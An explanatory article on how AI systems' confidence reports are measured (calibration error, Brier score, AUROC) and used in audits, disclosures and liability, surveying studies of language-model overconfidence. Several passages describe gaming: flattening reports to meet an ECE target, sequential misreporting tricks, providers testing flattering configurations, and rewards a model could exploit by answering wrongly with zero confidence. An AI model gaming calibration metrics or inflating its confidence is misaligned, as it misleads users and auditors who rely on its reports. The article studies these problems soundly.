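# Using AI systems' own confidence reports in audits and liability rules

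## What a confidence report is and how it is checked

A confidence report is any statement by an AI system of how likely its output is to be right. It may be a percentage, a phrase such as "probably", or a refusal to answer. Diagnostic software, credit models and chatbots all produce such reports, and people act on them. A doctor may order a second scan, a lender may pass a file to a clerk, and a reader may look something up. Auditors, regulators and courts have to decide how much weight to give a report that comes from the system they are examining.

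Suppose a hospital uses software to read X-rays of children's wrists. For one child the software outputs "no fracture, 90%". The doctor sends the child home, and a week later a second X-ray shows a break. An auditor reviewing the software asks how often it is right when it reports 90%. A court hearing the family's claim asks whether 90% was a sound figure for this child and whether the doctor could reasonably rely on it. The auditor can get an answer with enough past X-rays, but part of the court's question has no statistical answer.

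### Where the number comes from

In diagnostic software, the 90% is usually a classifier score. A program that sorts images into classes computes a score between 0 and 1 for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that the score behaves like a probability, even though it looks like one. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a tool that outputs 0.8 for lymphoma in a dog, which a vet might read as an 80% chance. According to the paper, an ideal tool would show the raw output next to a second figure that testers had checked against results. Scales also differ between products. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, point out that one mammography program scores from 1 to 10 while another uses percentages, and that a software update can change the score for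 the same image from 3 to 2.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. One measure of confidence, the token probability of an answer, combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens, often as a geometric mean, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is about 0.71. This measures how likely the model is to write those words after the preceding text, not how likely they are to be true. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. An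 auditor can therefore learn very little from a token probability without the prompt.

Stated confidence is what a language model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes numerical replies from hedging words, which leave the reader to infer a degree of confidence. Words are an unreliable measure of confidence even among experts. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, radiologists asked to define "high confidence" gave ten different meanings, including that the image was good and that the finding was familiar.

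A tester can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers are the same, the confidence is 0.7. This method detects inconsistent answers but misses any mistake that the model repeats every time.

Abstention means that a system declines to give an output, or passes the case to a person, because its confidence is low. It is therefore a kind of confidence report, although it gives no figure and the person who receives it does not see the threshold that usually lies behind it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that token-based and stated confidence both helped to predict when models would abstain, and that each added information the other lacked.

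The confidence measures an outsider can collect depend on their access to the model. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods which read a model's internal state need at least partial access to its workings, but anyone who can submit questions can ask the model to state its confidence, or repeat a question and count how often it gives the same answer. Token probabilities are available only if the company releases them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and could get no usable token probabilities from DeepSeek's models or from OpenAI's o3.

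### Comparing confidence with results

Whatever produced the number, the basic check is to compare it with what happened. A system is calibrated if, of the outputs to which it gives 80%, 80% turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(output is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite set of cases can test this for every possible p, so testers sort the reports into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The plot does not show how many cases each point represents, and a bin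 with few cases can fall off the diagonal by chance.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Take a system that gives 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence.

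| Reported confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 352 | 88% | 7 points too high | 0.028 |
| 75% | 400 | 280 | 70% | 5 points too high | 0.020 |
| 55% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 5 points too low | 0.010 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.058. A simpler measure, average overconfidence, subtracts overall accuracy from average confidence. Here average confidence is 79% and accuracy is 75.2%, so overconfidence is 0.038. This is smaller than the ECE because the 55% group is underconfident, which offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two groups. ECE, however, doesn't show the direction of the error. Michael and colleagues report both measures for that reason, and their models averaged 88% confidence against 79% accuracy. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest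 gap in any bin, which is 0.07 in this example.

Testers have to measure each system because its general type is a poor guide to how it will score. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was far more confident than accurate, while an older 5-layer network was close to calibrated. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

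### A perfect score for a useless report

A system that gives the same 1,000 answers but attaches 75.2% to every one has an ECE of zero, because all the reports fall into one bin and 75.2% of the answers in it are right. That is a better score than the system in the table gets, but the constant report is less useful to a reviewer who has time to check only 200 answers. With the graded reports, she can pick the 55% group and find 80 errors, whereas with the constant report she has to pick at random and will find about 50.

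The constant report lacks separation, which is how well confidence reports tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, which medical papers often call the c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. The graded system scores 0.66 and the constant system scores exactly 0.5.

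Some models do report nearly the same confidence every time. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose models, since replaced by newer ones, on wrist X-rays of 1,000 children, half of whom had fractures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reported a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. It classified 54.6% of the children correctly, and its confidence separated fractures from sound wrists barely better than a coin toss (an AUROC of 0.518). If the hospital's software had behaved this way, its 90% would have been no use in judging whether it was right.

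*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, stresses that two models with nearly identical separation can also differ sharply in calibration. For example, if the graded system reported 88%, 70% and 60% instead of 95%, 75% and 55%, its ECE would drop to zero, but its AUROC would stay at 0.66 because the order of the answers would not change.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing every report with the average of all the reports never raises ECE and often lowers it. The same was true of the other calibration measures known at the time. In the worked example, the average report is 79%. A system that reported 79% for every answer would cut its ECE from 0.058 to 0.038, but its reports would no longer rank the answers. A company with a target for ECE alone therefore has a reason to make its reports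 less informative.

Hartline and colleagues also built a measure without this flaw. It splits the reports at a confidence level, adds up the differences between report and outcome on each side, squares the two sums, and averages the result over all possible splits. Honest reports give the lowest expected score. Their result covers batches of cases whose outcomes arrive after all the reports are made. Gaming is harder to rule out when each outcome arrives before the next report. For example, suppose a forecaster reports 50% for 100 cases, and 54 come true. If the forecaster then reports 50% for eight more cases that plainly will not come true, the total becomes 54 out of 108, a perfect match. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes this trick and proves that, in the sequential setting, no measure that meets the basic requirements of a calibration measure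 can entirely remove the incentive to misreport, though approximately truthful measures are possible.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is older and simpler. It takes the difference between each report and the outcome (1 if the output was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares it, and averages the squares over all cases, so a lower score is better.

Let q be the true chance that an output is right and p the confidence the system reports. With probability q the output is right and the penalty is (1−p)². With probability 1−q it is wrong and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

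q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p−q)² + q(1−q).

The second term, q(1−q), reflects how uncertain the case is, and the system's report can't change it. The first term is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction. If the true chance is 60%, a report of 80% receives an average penalty of 0.28, while an honest report of 60% receives 0.24. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when only reporting the true chance minimizes the average penalty, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains.

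On the worked example the Brier score reverses the verdict of ECE. The graded system scores 0.178 and the constant system 0.186. A standard decomposition, derived step by step in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.0035. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall 75.2%, here 0.0123. Uncertainty is the score a system would get by always reporting the overall accuracy as its confidence, here 0.1865. Resolution improves the graded system's score by more than three times as much as calibration error worsens it.

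The Brier score is hard to use for a pass mark because it mixes the quality of the confidence reports with the difficulty of the cases. Even a perfectly calibrated system scores 0.24 on cases where it has a 60% chance of being right. An auditor can use the score to rank two systems on the same cases, but can learn almost nothing about calibration from a score of 0.18 without knowing what the cases were.

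Calibration and Brier scores are not enough to determine which of two systems is more useful. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* constructs two diagnostic systems that are both perfectly calibrated and have identical Brier scores. System A reports a risk of 0% for a sixth of patients, 50% for two thirds and 100% for the remaining sixth. System B reports about 21% for half the patients and 79% for the other half. System A is better for a clinic that treats anyone whose risk exceeds 25%, while System B is better for one that treats only patients above 50%. To judge whether a system's confidence reports are good enough, an auditor therefore has to know what decision they will inform and what risk threshold applies.

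### What a record of many cases says about one

All these measures describe a set of outputs. If the wrist software is calibrated, one in ten of its 90% reports is wrong, and the report on the child in the example may be one of those. The missed fracture does not prove that 90% was too high, and a correct reading would not have proved that it was right. A single error does, however, refute a report of exactly 100%.

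*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates the limit of calibration with two forecasters in a place where it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. One always announces 50%. The other has a crystal ball and announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are calibrated, but their reports differ by 50 points every day. A stricter test that checks odd days separately would fail the first forecaster, who still announces 50% when it always rains. Dawid shows that if such tests cover every pattern in the available information, any two forecasters who pass them must agree in the long run. Even then, a forecaster could change the figures for a finite number of individuals and still pass, so the tests can't establish a definitive risk for any one person.

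*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) treats the same limit as one of measurement, because data give averages over large groups and never the probability for one person. People can then disagree about which group to average over, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The child with the broken wrist is a patient of that hospital, but may also be six years old and may have been X-rayed on an old scanner. The software's 90% reports could be right nine times in ten over all children and seven times in ten for six-year-olds. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies this problem to the common claim that a score "means the same" for everyone once it is calibrated within, say, each racial group. Everyone belongs to many groups, and for any imperfect system one could define a group made up only of the cases it got wrong, so only a perfect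 predictor is calibrated in every group.

Group figures can still be useful under Hu's argument, but anyone who relies on one has to defend the choice of group. Results from the same hospital, in the same year and on similar patients are easier to defend than a worldwide average because they are clearly more relevant to the child.

The place and date of a calibration check matter a good deal, because calibration can get worse over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it put the average risk at 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it put the risk at 7.6%, and 2.8% died. A surgeon who relied on a 2001 calibration certificate in 2011 would have been misled.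 The model's separation, meaning how well it ranked patients by risk, showed no steady decline over the same years, so a check of separation alone would have missed the problem.

### Three uses

An audit is a systematic examination of a system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria. To use confidence reports as evidence, the auditor runs the system on a reference dataset of cases with known answers and compares the reports with the results. This method suits audits because both calibration and the auditor's question concern many cases. A conformity assessment is similar to an audit but more formal, and shows that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Either the maker or an outside body carries it out, depending on the product.

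Confidence reports are also disclosures to users, who need information they can act on. Bernstein and colleagues propose that hospitals run the software on their own past cases and show each score with its local error rates. In their example, 98% of mammograms that score 0.2 or higher are false alarms, and 0.24% of those that score lower are missed cancers. They have not yet tested whether this improves diagnosis. The best-calibrated display may not always serve the reader best. In the experiment behind *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged images of blood cells with help from a classifier that was 94% accurate, and later without it. Only those who had seen the classifier's original, underconfident probabilities, rather than the corrected ones, became better calibrated themselves. The experiment measured what people learned for later, unaided judgments, which is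 different from whether a display helps them get the current diagnosis right.

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, usually in the form of a duty to pay compensation. A liability claim concerns one event, and the 90% on the screen is part of that event because the doctor may have skipped a second look because of it. Calibration records can show what the maker knew or could have found out. If the software's 90% reports had been right only 70% of the time in that hospital, and the maker had the figures, that is relevant to the maker's conduct whether or not the software was right about this particular wrist. Civil courts commonly decide on the balance of probabilities, which, as Dawid notes, people typically take to mean a probability above 50%. A 90% report can therefore be mistaken for an answer to the legal question, when it describes at most how a class of X-rays turns out, and the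 parties can dispute which class to use.

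## How accurate language models are about their own confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest confidence report for an auditor to collect, and the only one most chatbot users can get. Repeated tests have shown that these reports carry some information but are usually too high. Researchers are less sure why the reports are too high, or whether training can fix the problem for questions unlike those in the training data.

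### Eleven models, six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues ran one of the broader tests, and they preregistered it, committing to their analysis in advance. They put six sets of questions to eleven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Five were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. They asked each model to reason briefly, answer, and give an honest probability between 0 and 1 that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers counted the highest as its confidence.

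Overall, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the results differed greatly between the sets of questions. The figures below for each set are averages over the eleven models.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 995 | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a US college entrance exam | 173 | 82% | 94% |
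| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a US law school entrance exam | 86 | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |

Weighting the rows by the number of questions gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the paper's headline figures, but the gap is also nine percentage points.

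The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, which makes confidence follow accuracy only loosely and so change too little as questions get harder or easier. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, reported 92% confidence on the science questions and got 97% right, but it reported 86% confidence on the logic puzzles and got 36% right.

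Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 97% of the same logic puzzles right but reported only 82% confidence, so it was underconfident on a test where GPT-4o was badly overconfident. Because a model can seem underconfident on easy questions and still be overconfident on hard ones, where people most need a warning, an auditor has to match the difficulty of the reference dataset to the work the system will do.

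On HaluEval, unlike on the other sets, each model was given an answer, told that the answer was its own, and asked only for its confidence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reported an average confidence of 96% in these answers, of which 52% were right. o3 reported an average of 54% and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

The averages cover only the questions for which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the logic set from 230 puzzles to 86. The researchers also dropped 54 replies in which a model wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. Those replies are confidence reports too, and a user might find them more helpful than a number.

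### LifeEval and true probabilities

Most tests can compare a confidence report only with whether the answer was right. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval so that they could compare it with a probability. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25 and asks at what age he will die. It also asks how likely the guess is to fall within five years of the truth. The life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance of dying at each age, supply the correct probability:

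P(death within r years of guess k) = Σ (chance of living to age i) × (chance of dying at age i once there), for every i from k − r to k + r.

If the model guesses 78, the sum covers ages 73 to 83. The result is still a group frequency for all men who reach 25, but the tester does not have to wait for anyone to die or worry that a small sample has distorted it. The researchers could also change the difficulty without changing the subject, by allowing an error of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average.

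The reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, and the chat models 0.150. Their guesses had similar average chances of being right, 54.2% and 52.8%, so the difference in ECE came almost entirely from their confidence reports. Across all models, stated confidence averaged 34.2% on the one-year questions, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% on the 20-year questions, where it was 92.0%. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 was the worst calibrated, with an average stated confidence of 80%. Its overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty, as it would if its stated confidence did not vary with difficulty.

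The life tables are public, and some models had probably memorised them. The researchers used another language model to check the written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence of memorisation in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Excluding every suspect response leaves only 35 to 45 for each of these three models, too few to draw firm conclusions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that reasoning models do well without memorised tables. Only one of its 751 responses showed strong signs of memorisation, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 on the 692 responses left after excluding suspect ones.

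Chat models also tended to round their confidence. It was a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval reports, compared with 61% for reasoning models. If a company using a chat model sends every answer with confidence below 86% to a person, raising the threshold to 90% will therefore change very little.

### Newer models

These eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have released several generations since. One source of later figures is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions on which the data company Scale AI measures calibration error as well as accuracy. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reported that these two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. The following table shows Scale AI's results for seven models as of 1 May 2026, taken from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's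 Last Exam*.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4% | 80% | 84% |
| Z.ai GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79% | 87% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| Meta Muse Spark | 41% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 97% |

Average confidence cannot be higher than the sum in the last column, and it is close to that sum when nearly all the confidence reports are too high. Accuracy differs more than tenfold between the first row and the last, but the sums all lie between 82% and 97%. Most likely, the models report similarly high confidence whatever their ability, and the better ones have lower calibration errors mainly because they get more questions right.

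The exam is meant to be hard, so the hard-easy effect alone would produce large errors, and the same models would have smaller errors on everyday questions. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the September 2026 revision replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so errors measured on the old and new versions are not comparable. Models released since May, such as Claude Fable 5.2, need their own tests.

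Such a test can be small. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) checked how well a September 2026 version of Jev, a commercial decision model, sorted customers' messages into 77 categories. Answers with a reported confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Fitting a single correction factor on 50 messages with known categories cut the calibration error by a third. The test cost $0.094 in model fees. It covers one task, but a bank with that task would learn more from it than from a general exam.

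A model's estimate of its overall ability is distinct from its confidence in one answer. In a quick experiment reported in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a general measure of model ability. The models underestimated their scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave about the same estimate as the much smaller Haiku 5.5. Letting the models search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. An auditor who asks a model how reliable it is at a task such as reading contracts should therefore give the reply very little weight.

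Large tests can go wrong as well. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) ran 24,000 trials on four models and concluded that the weakest was by far the most overconfident. That model, Kimi K2, averaged 95.7% confidence and 23.3% accuracy. But it scored only 6.6% on one four-option test, where random guessing would score about 25%, so the scoring software probably misread its replies. The paper also reports a mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence, which is impossible because scores between 0 and 100 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 35. An auditor who received only a provider's summary could not correct such errors, and would need the models' raw replies to find their cause.

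### The same answer, asked about differently

The way a tester asks for confidence can matter as much as the choice of model. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this further training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The further training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but increased the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE.

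The researchers then gave each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They put the same answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. When the model chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. For percentage replies, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 to 35 for the larger Qwen3.

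This suggests an easy remedy, which is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it and then ask for a rating. In the experiment, this reduced ECE by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for the verbal scale. Those gains probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. The models rated all four options for each question, so three in four of the rated answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced ECE. For a model that is already underconfident, as o3 was on most of the question sets above, this could worsen calibration. The finding also makes the HaluEval results harder to interpret, since that prompt told the models that the supplied answers were their own.

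The comparison between stated confidence and token probability depends just as much on method. Michael and colleagues could compare the two for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in most cases. Kim and Kang show why papers disagree on this. Across five models and four datasets, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.568 when measured after a bare question, but 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A tester could therefore find either method better using the same answers and the same stated confidence. Changing the prompt also reversed the ranking by ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

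Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Changing the prompt moved the result by 0.287, while switching between formulas for estimating calibration error moved it by 0.005 to 0.027. Kim and Kang also had the models rate answers without saying who had written them. Stated confidence differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and it changed with the way a correct answer was written.

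An expected calibration error (ECE) for a language model is incomplete without the exact prompt, the position of the answer in the conversation and the rule for marking answers right. Kim and Kang offer a checklist for reporting these choices. If a regulator wants to know how a product behaves, the test has to use the format customers will see, because a provider may get a much better figure by testing the base model or by asking about answers placed in the user's turn.

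### Signals inside the model

A model's confidence report may be poor for two reasons. The model may have no information that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may have that information but fail to express it. In the second case, a developer could improve the reports without making the model more capable.

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to predict something of interest. The researchers had each model answer every question 50 times, and fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations just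 before the model began to write. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares.

Miao and Ungar fitted a second probe to predict the confidence that the model would state. If the stated confidence drew on the same information as the first probe, the two probes' weights should be similar. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) stayed below 0.04 throughout the model. The researchers also averaged the activations for high and low confidence, and for high and low accuracy, and compared the two resulting directions. When the model rated its chances without solving the problem, the directions were slightly similar, at up to 0.26. When it rated and solved the problem in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar hypothesize that signs of effort in the activations may register as confidence.

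Finally, they changed the stated confidence directly by adding a fixed pattern to the activations, strong enough to move each stated figure to the level the first probe predicted. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral's model, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information and do not report it. The correlation of 0.80 is good evidence that the information exists. The drop in ECE is weaker evidence, because their correction required a set of problems with known answers from the same source as the test. Anyone with such a set could instead rescale the stated figures directly, as Islam did with 50 messages, and Miao and Ungar did not compare their method with this simpler one. They acknowledge that the separation they found may not hold in larger models. The correlation of 0.94 between stated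 confidence and true probability on LifeEval suggests that the two can be closely connected in reasoning models, at least on one kind of question.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) helps distinguish confidence figures that are badly scaled from those that lack information. When the forecasting model stated 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, only 44% of the time. A probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated figures, but the two had practically the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), which measures how well confidence scores rank correct forecasts above incorrect ones. Since the probe ranked the forecasts no better than the stated figures did, most of the fault lay in the scale, which a simple correction could fix. On questions from one news source, Al Jazeera, the AUROC of the stated figures dropped to 0.587,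 which rescaling cannot fix.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that, in the models and task it covers, stated confidence amounted to a yes-or-no check on whether the final output looked plausible. A probe could detect that the model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence did not reveal this. Such a model would report high confidence in a wrong answer that looked plausible, however flawed the process that produced it.

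Only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe, so an outside auditor would need the provider's help. A probe also needs cases with known answers, and its calibration needs checking like that of any other report. A provider that runs a probe will have a record of likely errors that its users never see, which could matter when a court asks what the provider knew.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

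*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the tests used to rank language models encourage guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better however small p is. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, a guess would earn p − 3(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 75%, so below that the model would do better to abstain.

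Kalai and colleagues reviewed the tests on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists Humanity's Last Exam among the tests that grade answers only as right or wrong. Scale AI publishes a calibration error for that exam, but the calibration error does not affect the accuracy score.

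This explains why models answer when they should abstain. It does not fully explain why their stated confidence is too high, since a model could guess every time and truthfully report 10% confidence. Inflated figures can persist because ordinary grading ignores stated confidence, and other parts of training may push it up. Michael and colleagues point out that if the people who rate a model's replies prefer a confident tone, training on their ratings will teach the model to sound confident.

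### Rewarding an accurate report

In reinforcement learning a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models usually give a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the score:

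reward = correct − (q − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0.

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the first term is worth p on average, and the penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the derivation of the Brier score. The average reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

An honest report, where the stated confidence q equals the chance p that the answer is right, scores p² on average. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, that is 0.36, while claiming 90% confidence would score 0.27. Since p² grows with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

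The reward needs both the point for a correct answer and the Brier penalty. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Some other strictly proper scores would not work in place of the Brier penalty. For example, the logarithmic score adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. With that score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct, reported with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

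Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, once on factual questions that require combining several documents and once on mathematics. They then tested it on the same kind of question and on several unfamiliar question sets. Each cell below shows the result of ordinary right-or-wrong training, followed by the result of training with the new reward.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
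|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Same kind | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| Factual questions | Six unfamiliar sets | 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five unfamiliar sets | 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.60 |

Ordinary training left the confidence reports about as good as chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC close to 0.5, where 0.5 is chance). It also made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse than before any reinforcement learning, when the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.40 and 0.45. The new reward improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones, with little or no loss of accuracy, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. After training on factual questions, the model's confidence was nearly perfectly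 calibrated on that kind of question and off by about 21 points on other kinds. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

The new reward reduced calibration error more than instructions did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty before reporting it lowered ECE on the factual questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that step. They also trained a second model solely to grade the first one's answers. On mathematics, this grader matched the ECE of the model trained with the new reward (0.10) and had a higher AUROC (0.78), but on unfamiliar datasets its ECE rose to 0.33 and its AUROC fell to 0.55.

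A later experiment suggests why the improvement only partly carries over. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' accuracy. In other subjects, they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. This training may therefore leave a model confident in mistakes it makes every time, which a user also can't catch by asking again.

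*RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps the method's reward for correctness and Brier penalty but also uses confidence estimates that the model outputs during its reasoning, before the final answer.

Because calibration differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions, a good calibration result in an audit applies only to the kind of question tested. A provider can honestly report an expected calibration error of 0.03 for a model whose confidence reports are far less reliable in a customer's field. The auditor needs to know which data was used in the calibration training and should also test the model on cases from outside that data.

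### What readers take from an answer

A well-calibrated confidence figure helps only if the reader interprets it correctly. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they saw the model's usual explanations. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

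The researchers then changed the explanations to express uncertainty when the model's internal confidence was low. Readers' estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at picking out the wrong answers. The usual explanations had therefore left out information that readers could use. Auditors also cannot establish what users will believe by testing only a model's numbers. A model may give well-calibrated percentages when an auditor asks for them, while its customers see only ordinary answers and judge them by length and tone.

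## A lender that misuses low confidence, and how an auditor can detect it

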